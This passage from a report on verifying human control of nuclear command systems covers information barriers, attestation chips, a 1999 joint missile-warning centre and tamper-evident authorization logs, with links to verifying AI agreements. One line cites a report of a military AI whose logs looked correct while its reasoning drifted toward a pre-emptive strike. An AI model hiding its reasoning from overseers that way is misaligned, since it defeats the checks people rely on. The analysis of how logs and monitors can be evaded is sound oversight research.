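The same team tried the method on blocks of aluminium and steel, using seven tubes and one beam. When the object matched the reference, the counts looked random, as expected. Three fakes, including a mirror image of the reference and one with a steel cube missing, failed by a wide margin. A fake with one steel cube replaced by aluminium was harder to detect, since a genuine object would give a result at least that suspicious about once in 77 tests. The experiment involved no nuclear material and viewed the object from one angle, so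 it showed only that the principle works on simple shapes.

The method still needs a genuine reference warhead, and the inspector has to check that the tubes and neutron source work as declared. But the host no longer has to build a computer that hides warhead data from the inspector.

### Old processors and circuits without software

Kütt and Glaser built their information barrier around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. They chose an old machine because the makers of its processor could hardly have planted a weakness aimed at an inspection device that did not yet exist. The processor has only 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one, and hobbyists have mapped all of them from photographs.

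The device sorts gamma rays into 12 energy bands and compares the counts with a template. The researchers measured a cobalt-60 source 150 times, then added a weak caesium-137 source and measured the two together another 150 times. The device clearly distinguished the two sets of measurements, and each measurement took two or three minutes. Its software takes up about 4,000 bytes, so an inspector could read all of it. The inspector would still need to know that the chip was an old one and not a modern copy in an old casing, and the researchers planned to examine chips with X-ray microscopes.

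Kowitt and colleagues built a barrier without software. It consists of about 500 ordinary electrical parts, mostly a centimetre or so across, and counts neutrons only during time windows that the parties have agreed. Only 15 of the parts carry sensitive signals. In a test at PNNL, the device compared enriched uranium, standing in for a real warhead part, with depleted uranium, standing in for a fake. The measured ratios were 0.372 and 0.482, a difference about six times the uncertainty. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam would stop inspectors from using the ratio to work out the warhead's composition.

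The researchers acknowledge that they have not defined a procedure for certifying the parts, and that the detector, its power supply and the neutron generator also need authentication. They have not tested whether the device would detect a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. Still, the trend is encouraging for small devices with one fixed task, but less so for command software, which has many tasks and runs on modern chips.

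### Fingerprints and trusted hardware

The software counterpart of a template is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, typically 256 ones and zeros, that changes if any part of a file changes. When an agreement begins, the host could give the inspector the hash of its launch-control program. The inspector could not reconstruct the program from the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different program with the same hash. A matching hash two years later would mean that the file had not changed.

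A bare hash is less safe for short secrets. If a setting has only 10,000 possible values, the inspector can hash them all and see which one matches. Cryptographers prevent this with a commitment, in which the host adds a long random number before hashing and keeps the number secret. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) uses commitments in a system for tracking warheads. It also combines hash functions, including a Russian standard, so that neither side has to rely solely on the other's. The developers have a working prototype but say more research is needed on the standards used by China and India.

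Even if a file matches the declared software, the launch computer may be running a different one. Attestation is meant to address this by providing hardware-backed evidence of which software a computer is running. Typically, a protected chip hashes each program as the computer starts. The inspector sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs the number together with the hashes, using a secret key that never leaves it. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hashes with the declared ones. Because the random number is new each time, the host computer cannot reuse an old answer.

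The chip does the job of the information barrier and creates the same mutual suspicion. The inspector must believe that it hashes the program that actually runs, and the host must believe that it reveals nothing but the hash. Random selection could help here too. The host could supply ten chips, and the inspector could pick one for the launch computer and send five others to a laboratory. But the laboratory would have to find a hidden fault among millions or billions of transistors, and Kowitt and colleagues think current methods cannot rule one out.

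Researchers who want to verify agreements on AI are working on much of this hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) relies on secure boot, which lets a computer start only approved software, and requires that nobody be able to disable it secretly. The paper also recommends Confidential Computing, which shields data from the computer's operator during processing. The UK AI Security Institute has used this kind of technology in a pilot to run confidential safety evaluations with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Everyone in that pilot was willing to cooperate, but a launch computer would belong to a state with strong reasons to cheat or to suspect cheating.

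Deciding who approves the software is also much harder for nuclear weapons. The hardware vendor normally approves it, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a trusted verifier might take over if the parties distrust the vendor. An AI company might accept that arrangement, but a nuclear-armed state would not let a rival decide whether its launch computers could start. Inspectors could therefore at most read the hashes, but not block a program.

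*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates how soon such tools could be ready:

| Tool | Feasibility | Time needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that sign data securely | Medium | 1–3 years | Many AI chips can already do it, but may not withstand a determined attacker |
| Chips and packaging that reveal tampering | High | 1–5 years | They reveal tampering but do not prevent it |

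The estimates are for AI chips, which companies buy by the thousand and replace often. Launch equipment may stay in service for decades, and a state would want to test any new part for a long time. Baker, whose study compares nuclear verification with AI treaties, points out that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. If attestation followed the same pattern, it would have to be shown to work in data centres before any government considered it for a missile base.

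### Proofs about a secret program

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle confirm one property of a program while keeping the rest secret, as an attribute measurement does for a warhead. The two sides would write a public rule, such as "the program sends no launch order unless both officers' inputs are on". The host would commit to its program and construct a formal proof that the program obeys the rule. It would then prove in zero knowledge that it holds a valid formal proof about the committed program, without revealing the program or the formal proof. Attestation would connect that commitment to the software in the launch computer.

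The rule itself would still reveal something about what the system treats as an order. Each extra question from the inspector would reveal a little more, just as each extra threshold would in a plutonium measurement.

The warhead-tracking prototype shows that parts of this method work in a simulation, but its proofs are about warhead records, which are much simpler than a program's behaviour. Formal proofs of large programs are difficult to produce, and converting them into zero-knowledge form adds a great deal of computation. For now, the method is plausible for a program of a few thousand lines but speculative for a whole command system.

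Inspectors could also compare how machines behave. Differential fuzzing gives two systems the same varied inputs and compares their responses. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) applies it to arms control equipment. The method is better suited to detecting tampering in a sensor than to finding hidden code in a launch program when only one rare input would trigger that code.

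### Where the analogy fails

A matching hash shows that a program is the one that was declared, but not how it behaves. If the declared program contains an automated launch path, the hash will still match at every later inspection. Even giving inspectors the whole file of a machine-learning model might not show them how it behaves. Researchers have begun to trace how such models reach their answers, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods cannot yet provide evidence that AI experts would generally accept.

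There is also no agreed reference program to compare others against. A warhead from a deployed missile makes a good template because the inspector only wants to know whether other objects are warheads of the same kind. Inspectors could be fairly sure that a program taken from a working launch centre was the real one, but this would not show whether it leaves the decision to people, which is what they want to know. A match with that program would help answer this only if somebody had examined at least one copy in full or relied on a proof.

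Undeclared computers are also a bigger problem than undeclared warheads, because a single hidden computer that can launch the missiles by itself would defeat the ban.

Finally, software needs frequent updates, whereas a warhead can sit unchanged for years. Each update changes the hash, so the inspectors need a new reference and perhaps a new proof. If a state discovered a security flaw during a crisis, it would have to leave the flaw in place or install a fix that its rival had not checked. The rival could interpret the sudden hash mismatch as preparation for an automatic launch.

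These problems are smallest for a simple device that never changes. A state could put a circuit of a few hundred ordinary parts between its software and its launch equipment. The circuit would be designed to pass a signal only when two key switches are closed, and it would have no program to hash or update. Inspectors could X-ray circuits chosen at random from a batch, but they would still have to take the host's word that every launch signal passed through one of these circuits.

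## The 1999 joint warning centre in Colorado

From 30 December 1999 until mid-January 2000, Russian officers sat beside Americans at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado and watched reports from the American missile-warning system. The Russians saw an agreed result, but the equipment that produced it stayed secret, as with the warhead devices that had red and green lamps. The two governments later signed an agreement for a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened.

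### Why a date error was worrying

Many older computers stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000), the danger was that a failing satellite, radar or data link would report an attack that was not happening, and leaders would have only 6 to 10 minutes to decide on a response. Neither government expected the date error to launch a missile. False reports could also occur without a date error. In January 1995, Russian radars picked up a research rocket launched from Norway that looked like an American Trident missile.

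Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed in September 1998 to create a permanent joint warning centre in Russia, but it could not be built before the end of 1999. Garamone (1999), in *Russia, U.S. to Set Up Joint Early Warning Center*, reports that the United States therefore proposed a temporary centre in Colorado, and that Russia accepted in February 1999. Russia broke off the talks that spring to protest against NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo. The two defence ministers, William Cohen and Igor Sergeyev, signed the agreement on 13 September.

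### What the officers saw

The centre, officially the Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability, cost $4.5 million. The Arms Control Association reported that 18 Russian officers were due to arrive on 21 December, while the Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* puts the number at 19. Crews of three Russian officers, three American officers and two American military translators staffed the centre around the clock.

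The joint crews got their data from NORAD, whose command post is under nearby Cheyenne Mountain. NORAD's own staff could see raw sensor data, but the joint crews received only "processed" information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center*. For each launch, they could share seven facts: the time and place of liftoff, the direction of flight, the time and place of impact, the type of booster, and whether there was one missile or several. The joint watch covered only launches with a range of at least 500 kilometres.

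Russia supplied no electronic data. American officials had wanted reports from both warning systems, but Russian officials did not want to reveal their system's strengths and weaknesses. They could pass on information orally over a secure telephone line between the centre and Moscow. The two countries also installed seven redundant links between their national leaders, and more between their nuclear command centres, according to FCW's *DOD to monitor bases worldwide* (1999). The crews tried out a secure website where each country could announce its rocket launches in advance.

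On 31 December American satellites detected Scud missiles that Russia had fired at Chechnya. This was the centre's one notable detection, and it was unrelated to computers. The Los Angeles Times reported three missiles, while Nextgov's *Koskinen says U.S. all clear for now; Russian scud a Y2K dud* (1999) mentioned only one. The Scuds flew less than 500 kilometres, so the agreement did not require anyone to report them. Because Russia knew exactly when and where it had fired them, it may have learned something about how well American satellites could see short-range missiles.

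Nobody reported a false attack warning, but the Pentagon could not say whether the Russian system had worked properly. At the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000) on 4 January, Deputy Secretary John Hamre said he had seen no sign of a failure. He agreed that the United States would know of a fault in Russia's radars or satellites only if the Russians reported it, and he thought they probably would not. He said this was why the United States had invited Russian officers to watch American screens.

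The most serious date failure that the Pentagon reported left it unable to process data from one of its own reconnaissance satellite systems for several hours. Engineers had tested the system in segments because it was always in use. Every segment had passed, and the failure appeared only when the segments ran together.

### Why the Moscow centre never opened

Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed on 4 June 2000 to set up a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) in Moscow. Under the White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000), both countries would supply processed reports from their satellites and radars, in near real time if possible. The reports would contain the same seven facts as in Colorado but not identify the sensors that made the detection. The exchange would start with the two countries' own long-range missiles and space rockets, then add their shorter-range missiles, and finally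 other countries' launches that might threaten or confuse either side. Sixteen Americans and 81 Russians would work at the centre, most of the Russians as guards.

The Pentagon expected to spend about a year renovating an old schoolhouse in the north-east of the city. The Department of Defense's *US-Russia Shared Early Warning Agreement* (2000) put the cost at roughly $7 million, which the two countries would share. But the memorandum banned construction until the governments had agreed who would pay for any damage, and it left taxes and customs duties to be settled later.

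Those two questions held up the project for years. Fox News reported that Russia wanted the United States to pay tax on the equipment it brought in and to accept liability for the construction. The lawyers were still arguing in 2008, according to a leaked State Department cable, *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008). When the Russians asked what damage the Americans had in mind, the Americans' examples included an accident in the car park and a drunken visitor who destroyed a computer. The Russian negotiators agreed, subject to approval in Moscow, that the two governments would not sue each other. They would not give American contractors the same protection, and said they could not defend such an exemption in the Russian parliament.

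The dispute over liability for parking accidents was real, but it seems unlikely to have stopped the project alone. Governments that badly wanted the centre would probably have resolved it. The American draft borrowed its liability terms from a 2006 agreement on disposing of plutonium, so the two governments had already settled the question for much more dangerous work. Relations had also worsened. Arms Control Today's *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle* reports that in 2007 two Russian officials said Moscow would lose interest in the centre if Washington put missile interceptors in Poland.

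### Sharing the output and hiding the system

The Pentagon had decided not to merge the two countries' data at the JDEC, so each country's reports would appear on a separate screen and officers would compare the screens by eye. An error in one system would stand out, because the other country's sensors and programs would be unlikely to produce the same error at the same time. The officers could consult each other and call home before anyone acted on the false report.

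This works for accidents but much less well for deliberate attacks. A Russian officer who saw missiles on his own screen and none on the American one would still have to trust the American screen. An attacking country would also keep its missiles off the feed. The Jamestown Foundation's *Poland, Norway and Turkey to Share Early Warning Radar Data with Russia* cites the military analyst Pavel Felgenhauer, who expected Russian officers to distrust radar data from Poland for much the same reason. The Pentagon accepted this limit in 2000, when it was more worried about misread events than about an intentional launch.

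Sharing only processed reports also makes false alarms harder to detect. When a training tape caused a false alarm at NORAD in 1979, Americans discovered the mistake by checking the raw data from their satellites, which showed no launches, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000). The Russians in Colorado had no raw data. If a fault in NORAD's processing software had produced a false attack, their screens would have shown it too. The problem would be worse if a machine-learning model did the processing, because people would find that step the hardest to check.

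### Comparing AI-assisted warnings

Two states could use the same format to compare warning systems that rely on AI. Each would keep its model, code and sensor data, and hand over only the seven facts. Suppose a ship in the Atlantic launches a satellite, and the two systems produce these invented reports:

| Item | State A's report | State B's report |
|---|---|---|
| Launch time | 06:14 | 06:15 |
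| Launch place | 10°14′ N, 35°02′ W | 10°16′ N, 35°01′ W |
| Type | Space rocket | Submarine-launched missile |
| Direction | 45° | 48° |
| Impact area | None | State B's territory |
| Impact time | None | 06:40 |
| Number | Single | Single |

Both systems detected the rocket and calculated roughly the same path, but State B's wrongly classified it as a weapon, much as Russian radars had misidentified the rocket from Norway. Both states could discover the error without revealing how their systems work. To prevent State B from copying State A's answer, each state could first send a cryptographic commitment to its report, then reveal the report only after receiving the other's commitment.

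Future launches are a better test than past ones, especially launches by other countries that neither state knows about in advance. Past launches that both states agree on would be the easiest to start with, but each state already knows the right answers, and its engineers may have trained the model on those launches. The host could also rerun the program until it gave a good result.

Such a comparison would measure missed launches fairly well. If a system detected all of 300 launches in a year, its true miss rate would probably be below 1 per cent, at least for launches of that kind. False alarms are much harder to measure because they are rare. A system that averages three a year has about a 5 per cent chance of producing none in a given year, so one year without any is weak evidence of a low rate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one every ten years, the two states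 would need 30 years without a false alarm.

Synthetic test cases could help fill this gap. The two sides could invent thousands of difficult situations, such as sunlight on high clouds or a satellite launch towards the other country, and count how often each system reported an attack. But a foreign team writing the sensor data would have to know what the host's sensors can detect. If the host wrote the data from an agreed description, it could make the cases easy. The tests would also have to run on a separate copy of the system, because a simulated attack that leaked into the live one could cause another false alarm like the one in 1979. The copy might not behave like the original, and the Pentagon's reconnaissance failure showed that software can pass its tests and still fail in full operation.

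Error rates are also military secrets. If one state learned that the other's system often missed launches from a particular stretch of ocean, it would know where to put its submarines. The states could reduce this risk by comparing only false alarms, or by using a device that reported whether each system had met an agreed standard. Russia refused to share data even in 1999, when relations were much better than they are now, and some analysts thought it wanted to hide how far its system had decayed.

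### What the reports cannot show

Even a perfect record would not show how leaders use a warning in a crisis. Hamre said that Russian commanders would not act rashly if a screen went blank, because they would also see that American bombers had not dispersed, submarines had not left port in unusual numbers and the president was at a ceremony rather than in a bunker. In a crisis, the bombers might well have dispersed and the president might be in a bunker. The same false report would then look much more convincing, even though the software's error rate had not changed. Operators might also make the system more sensitive, in which case the results from peacetime tests would no longer apply.

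The reports also would not show whether the system can launch missiles automatically. A program can send the same seven facts to a foreign officer's screen, a general's desk and a missile's launch circuit, and the foreign officer could not tell where else they went. But if a model did badly in the tests, a rival would have good grounds to demand stronger assurances that a person checks its warnings.

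### Proposals to revive data exchange

David Heiner, a recent graduate in international security, proposes joint data exchange centres for the United States, Russia and China in *Missile Defense, The Future of Arms Control, and the Three-Body Problem* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The countries would share launch data and flight measurements, with filters to hide sensitive details. He takes the filters from a 2012 proposal by former American, Russian and German officials for cooperation on missile defence. He mainly wants to show that missile defences remain limited, and does not suggest comparing AI-assisted warnings. He admits that China may stay out at first, because it regards Western requests for transparency as attempts to probe its capabilities and limit its rise. His plan therefore starts with the United States and Russia, whose previous attempt at a joint centre failed before construction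 began.

*From declaration to feasibility*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations after the Shenzhen summit of November 2026, suggests a more modest step. The three countries would notify one another before certain missile and space launches, and China would set up a centre for these messages like those in Washington and Moscow. Russia already has notification agreements with both the others. China has no such agreement with the United States, but it voluntarily gave notice of missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

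A launch notification would give two states an agreed account of a launch to compare with their warning systems' reports. The notification alone does not show how well any warning system works, because it comes from the country that launches the missile. Washington and Moscow could try this comparison with launches they already announce, and exchange the reports over existing links. They would not need a building in Moscow or an agreement on who pays for damaged equipment.

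## Tamper-evident records of human authorization

An inspector who examines an armed drone cannot tell whether it will continue to wait for a human order, because a software update could later remove that requirement. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed that states keep a sealed record of the human decision behind each attack by a remotely operated weapon. An international body could ask to see the record if it suspected that a machine had acted alone. The proposal was written for drones, but a state could seal the orders in a nuclear command system in the same way.

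### The 2013 proposal and what followed

The record of an attack would include the video and data on the operator's screen, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands the console received. It would also include codes for the operator and the responsible commander, perhaps held in physical keys that both carried at all times and that the weapon needed to work. A recorder would hash the last stretch of this data, up to and including the order to attack, and store the hash with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call the recorder a "glass box" because both sides would know its hardware and software.

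The state would keep the full records, while inspectors would collect only the hashes and times and check that the boxes worked. A second glass box on the weapon would record when it fired. If the console's time stamp was later than the shot, the operator's command could not have caused the shot. After a suspicious attack, the international body would ask for the record and check it against the stored hash. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, added that inspectors might also open a quota of records at random.

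Gubrud and Altmann thought a package of measures including these records could verify a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people and nonstrategic military targets. They expected that strategic weapons might need stronger measures, so they did not claim that the records could verify human control of nuclear forces.

Gubrud acknowledged that the paper received little recognition at first. Altmann made the case again in Lawfare in 2024, and Kallenborn's *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025) also calls for checks after the event, drawing on drone forensics. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states might instead want to prove to each other in advance that their drones are configured to require a human in the loop. Diplomatic support for a treaty has grown, and 76 states now favour negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's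 *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). But no armed force is publicly known to use recorders that a rival could check.

Military research has focused more on tamper-evident technology than on using it to record human authorization. In 2016 the Pentagon's research agency DARPA awarded $1.8 million to Galois, which had used mathematical proofs to check Amazon's software, and Guardtime Federal, whose product detects changes to data. The money paid for a formal proof that the product worked correctly. The DARPA programme manager, Timothy Booher, named nuclear command and control among the areas where data integrity is very important, according to Nextgov's *Even the US Military Is Looking at Blockchain Technology* (2016). Reporters called the product a blockchain, but Todd (2016), in *Blockchain to Secure Nuclear Weapons?*, objected that it only time-stamped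 data.

Booher wanted to know whether an intruder had been inside an American system, but a rival would want to know whether the Americans had altered their own records, which is harder to determine. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for logging the actions of AI programs, criticises a commercial service because customers have to trust the company that runs the log, an arrangement that fails if the company is a party to the dispute.

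Arms control engineers had already faced this problem with earthquake sensors designed to monitor a nuclear test ban. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes how engineers sealed the sensors in steel tubes, set them in concrete and had them sign their data. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. A state might disown an embarrassing signature by claiming that the official who held the key had defected, so the engineers designed each sensor to generate its own key after both sides had sealed it. This works for a sensor, but a record of human authorisation needs a key that a person uses.

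### Altering one record in a chain

A tamper-evident log links its records so that a later change leaves a mismatch. A short history in *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping around 1990. In the invented log below, each record contains a time, an order number, an officer's signature and the hash of the record before it. The last column gives the hash of the whole record, shortened to four characters.

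| Record | Time | Order | Signature | Hash of previous record | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | 41 | Officer A | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:20 | 42 | Officer B | 7c1e | 03fa |
| 3 | 09:45 | 43 | Officer A | 03fa | b95d |

Suppose order 42 was for a test launch, and the missile left at 09:15, five minutes before Officer B approved it. To hide this, the state changes the time in record 2 to 09:10. Officer B signed a record that gave 09:20, so the signature no longer matches. The altered record also has a new hash, say e246, which doesn't match the 03fa stored in record 3.

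The state can repair both faults by ordering Officer B to sign the new version, copying the new hash into record 3, and having Officer A sign that record again. Every check inside the log now succeeds. But the hash of record 3 has changed from b95d to, say, 1d77, and anyone who kept the old value will see the difference. The signatures protect the state from an intruder or a rogue officer, but do little to reassure a rival, because the state employs everyone who signs.

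The other party therefore needs a copy of the latest hash, deposited before the state has a reason to change the records. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a log for biological-safety software, makes the same point about an administrator who controls both the log and the program that checks it. Such an administrator could also delete records from the end of the log. If record 3 is deleted, the first two records still form a valid chain, so each deposit should include the number of records as well as the hash.

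A deposited hash protects only the records made before it, so a state that deposits one every hour can still rewrite up to an hour of records. The other party can also limit backdating by sending a fresh random number every hour, which the state must include in its next record. This shows that the state wrote that record after it received the number and before it deposited the hash that covers the record.

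A state that shares its log with two rivals might keep two versions and show each rival a different one. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, call for those who check a log to compare the hashes they have received. Washington and Beijing, for example, would have to compare the hashes Moscow had given them. A state without a willing partner could publish its hashes. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, proposes something similar for missiles. A state could publish protected declarations on its own initiative and use public random numbers to choose which empty silos to show to satellites.

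### Showing one entry without the rest

To check a single record in a chain, the other party has to work through every record between that one and a deposited hash. A tree avoids this. With eight records, the state hashes each one, hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, pairs those to get two, and combines the last two into a single root, which it deposits.

To show record 5, the state hands over that record and the hashes of record 6, of the pair 7 and 8, and of the group 1 to 4. The checker hashes record 5, combines the result with each of the three hashes in that order, and should arrive at the deposited root. If the state mixed a long random number into each record before hashing it, the three hashes reveal nothing useful about the other seven records.

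The saving grows with the size of the log. For 80 million records, Crosby and Wallach report that a chain might require 800 megabytes to prove that one record is present, while their tree needs 3 kilobytes. They also designed a way to prove that a search has returned every record of a given type, so a state could show its March exercises and prove that it had left out none that were in the log. Certificate Transparency, a public system, uses such trees to protect billions of the certificates that identify websites, according to *Right to History* (2026).

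Philippe, Glaser and Felten, in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, apply the same structure to North Korea's nuclear sites. They divide the map into 151,200 points and give each one an entry in the tree, although they expect only 100 to 200 real sites. Each remaining entry contains a sealed statement that the point is empty. North Korea could bring the root to the first meeting on a slip of paper, then reveal sites one at a time. If the United States suspected a location, it could ask for that entry, and North Korea would have to show either a declared site or its earlier statement that the place was empty.

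Hashing the entries in a command log does not by itself hide how busy a force is. Gubrud and Altmann wrote that a stolen database of their identifiers would yield no useful intelligence, but each identifier includes a time stamp, so a thief could count the attacks and see when they happened. To prevent this, the log could add one entry every minute, whether or not anything had happened. Most entries would be dummies containing only a random number and the statement "no order", so an outsider could not tell a quiet day from a crisis.

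A log with one entry per minute has 525,600 entries a year, which fit into a hash tree with 20 levels. If a rival detected a missile launch by satellite at 14:05, it could ask for the entries around that minute, and the state would need only 20 hashes to prove what each entry contained. A dummy entry at the time of a real launch would be strong evidence that the order had bypassed the log.

Random checks, however, would work badly. If 500 of the year's entries were real, a rival that opened 100 at random would have only a 9 per cent chance of finding a real one. The rival would instead have to request entries related to events it had observed, or search by type, which would give up some secrecy about numbers. The entries would also need a fixed size with room to spare. If a crisis produced more orders in a minute than an entry could hold, the state would have to delay some records or reveal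 that the log was overflowing.

### Records from a nuclear command system

According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, an American nuclear weapon is supposed to detonate only if the president or a lawful successor has authorised its use (authorisation), the weapon has sensed the right physical conditions, such as zero gravity on a missile's flight (environment), and the commanding officer has given an unambiguous command (intent). Authorisation and intent are human acts by different people, so a useful log would record them separately. A single entry reading "order approved" could hide the fact that a machine composed the order and the crew merely carried it out.

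| Event | What the log could contain | What a rival could compare it with | What an opened record might give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise with a test missile | Order, signatures of those who approved and launched, times | Satellite and radar data on the launch | How fast a crew works |
| Change of alert level | Order, approving officer, time | Images of bombers or mobile launchers moving | How long the forces take to respond |
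| Authentication test | Test message number and each crew's answer | Perhaps intercepted radio signals | How often crews fail |
| False alarm | Time of the warning, each officer's assessment, time of cancellation | Usually nothing | Which sensors make mistakes |

Test launches offer the best check because the rival measures the launch time independently. The state would need to record the approval and the launch on separate devices, as Gubrud and Altmann suggested for drones, to show which came first. Changes of alert are harder to match with the log, since satellites may photograph an airfield hours after the order. Logs of authentication tests would probably be more useful to the state that owns them than to a rival.

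Records of false alarms would be the most informative and the hardest to check. In 1983, a log at the Soviet warning centre might have shown the satellite alarm, the time, and Petrov's judgement that the alarm was false. An American who read that entry would have learned that a person had real responsibility at that point in the system, which a written pledge cannot show. But the entry would also have revealed that the new Soviet satellites were unreliable, so Moscow would never have shared it at the time.

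The North Korean proposal suggests a partial answer. Philippe and colleagues put their data in layers, with one sealed message inside another. A state could open the outer layer to show that an officer had assessed a warning and rejected it, and leave the sensor data sealed for another twenty years. The rival would get some evidence soon and could check the rest once the equipment was obsolete. This still depends on the state recording incidents that embarrass it, and the state has a strong reason to leave out an alarm that its software nearly turned into a launch.

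### What a sound log leaves open

A log with perfect hashes and prompt deposits can still omit an order. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), another design for AI programs, lists gaps that also matter here: the log may miss messages, systems may communicate through unauthorised channels, and a machine may carry out a different action from the one a person approved. Engineers could close some of these gaps by making the launch equipment reject any order without a fresh log entry, but a broken recorder could then block an authorised launch. Military planners would demand an emergency bypass, which a state could use to cheat.

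A valid signature shows that someone or something used the key. Gubrud and Altmann concede it "is difficult" to prove that a particular person gave a command. They would rely on the physical keys and on video of hands at the controls. But a program connected to the keys could sign as quickly and correctly as an officer. The hash shows that nobody has changed the video since the recorder sealed it, but a state could have staged or generated the scene beforehand.

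Splitting the key between two people makes it harder for either one to misuse it. *Nuclear Command and Control* explains how cryptographers do this with simple geometry. The secret is the point where a line crosses an axis, and each officer holds one other point on the line. Countless lines pass through a single point, so neither officer can find the secret alone, but together their points determine the line and reveal it. A valid order then requires both points, but the mathematics cannot distinguish two officers from a computer that holds both.

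Even an officer's authentic signature may have little thought behind it. In 2007 the US Air Force lost track of six hydrogen bombs for 36 hours after crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded them onto a plane by mistake. Five safeguards should have caught the error. The handlers in the storage area used an out-of-date schedule. One ground crew moved the missiles without waiting for the inspection to finish, and the crew that inspected them did not look through the glass portholes at the warheads. Nobody at the control centre checked the numbers the driver called in, and the navigator did not look at the wing that carried the live weapons. The airmen had replaced the official procedure with an informal checklist.

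If each of them had signed a tamper-evident log, the log could have contained five authentic approvals and no sign of a problem. A log that also stored what each person saw, as Gubrud and Altmann propose, would let investigators determine whether the warning signs had been visible. It would not show whether anyone had noticed the signs, or whether an officer who approved a machine's advice had judged it independently. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a similar gap in software, where an AI system's authentication logs could look correct while its internal reasoning moved towards a pre-emptive strike.

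The remaining weakness is that a second command path, such as an automatic system kept switched off until a crisis, could bypass the log. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* identifies the same weakness in its own scheme for signed computing records, which does not cover undeclared computers.

The log might still make a hidden system harder to test. If a shared log had existed during the 1984 Perimetr test, Washington could have asked for the entry covering the command rocket's launch, and Moscow would have had to show a human order or reveal that there was no entry. But Moscow could have prepared by having an officer sign during the test, even if the wartime version would need no officer, so the log would have exposed a careless violation but probably not a well-planned one.

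### Whether anyone would read the log

Nobody would audit a log after a nuclear war. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a 1975 RAND report gave "about seven minutes" as the time from a president's launch decision to Minuteman missiles reaching high altitude. An hourly deposit would be too slow to be useful, and even an instant one would give the rival nothing it could act on. Gubrud and Altmann expected the prospect of an inquiry to deter states from letting machines fire. That is plausible in a conventional war, where a drone may attack hundreds of times and courts and governments survive to investigate. But the prospect of an inquiry would do little to deter a leader deciding whether to fire a nuclear arsenal.

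The stronger argument for a log is its use in peacetime. Crews rehearse launches many times for every real crisis, and rehearsals shape what they will do in one. Over several years, opened records could show whether people had approved the orders in test launches, how long approval took and whether the practice was changing. If the time between a warning and an officer's approval fell from four minutes to ten seconds, a rival would have good reason to ask what had replaced the officer's work. Crosby and Wallach point out that tampering goes undetected if nobody examines a log, so the method requires regular requests to open records anyway.

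This reply is convincing about routine practice but not about emergencies, because a force could follow its procedures in every exercise and switch to another mode in a crisis, as Perimetr was designed to do. The log would also have some value after a single accidental launch, if both governments survived it. The launching state could disclose the entries for the minutes before the launch and show that they contained no order. Its rival would not have time to check them before deciding how to respond, and could reasonably suspect that the order had been sent another way, but the record might help the two governments stop further strikes afterwards.

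### Secrecy and cyber risk

A complete history of a country's alerts, failures and false alarms would be valuable to any foreign intelligence service. Most of this information already exists in separate military archives, but the log would collect it in one place. Gubrud and Altmann reduce the risk by leaving the full records with the state. The hashes could leave the command network through a data diode, so sending them out need not give an attacker a way into the network. The recorder would still be a new device beside launch equipment, with faults of its own.

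A recorder designed partly by a rival could also send information it was not meant to send. Under the Carter administration, the United States considered moving 100 missiles among 1,000 silos. A sensor in each would report to Moscow only whether the silo held a missile. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia, realised that the Soviet side could hide extra information in the signatures. Some signature methods use a random number, and a device can try different numbers until the signature contains a chosen pattern. Ten hidden bits would be enough to identify any one of the 1,000 silos and so reveal the location of a missile.

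ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports a reader's doubts about parts of Simmons's story, including which missile the plan involved. It also says that the National Security Agency thought the trick was easy to prevent. The danger itself is real, and the usual remedy is a signature method in which the device makes no random choices. For a command log, the state could also build the recorder itself and let its rival inspect randomly chosen copies.

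Hash functions also become less secure over time. Philippe and colleagues note that, after years of warnings, researchers found two different documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older standard. A state that could create such pairs at will might prepare two versions of a record and choose between them later. Combining hash functions, as *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* does, reduces this risk. The parties could also reseal old records with newer methods while they still trusted the originals.

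A mismatch also doesn't show who changed the record or why. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* claims only that its method can distinguish an unchanged record from one that no longer matches the deposited hash. A third country that broke into the archive could alter one old record and make an honest state appear to have cheated, possibly during a crisis. A disk failure could have the same effect. The state could protect itself by keeping copies in several places, since a single copy that still matched the hash would show what the original record contained.

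## Experiments on how decision support influences the person who decides

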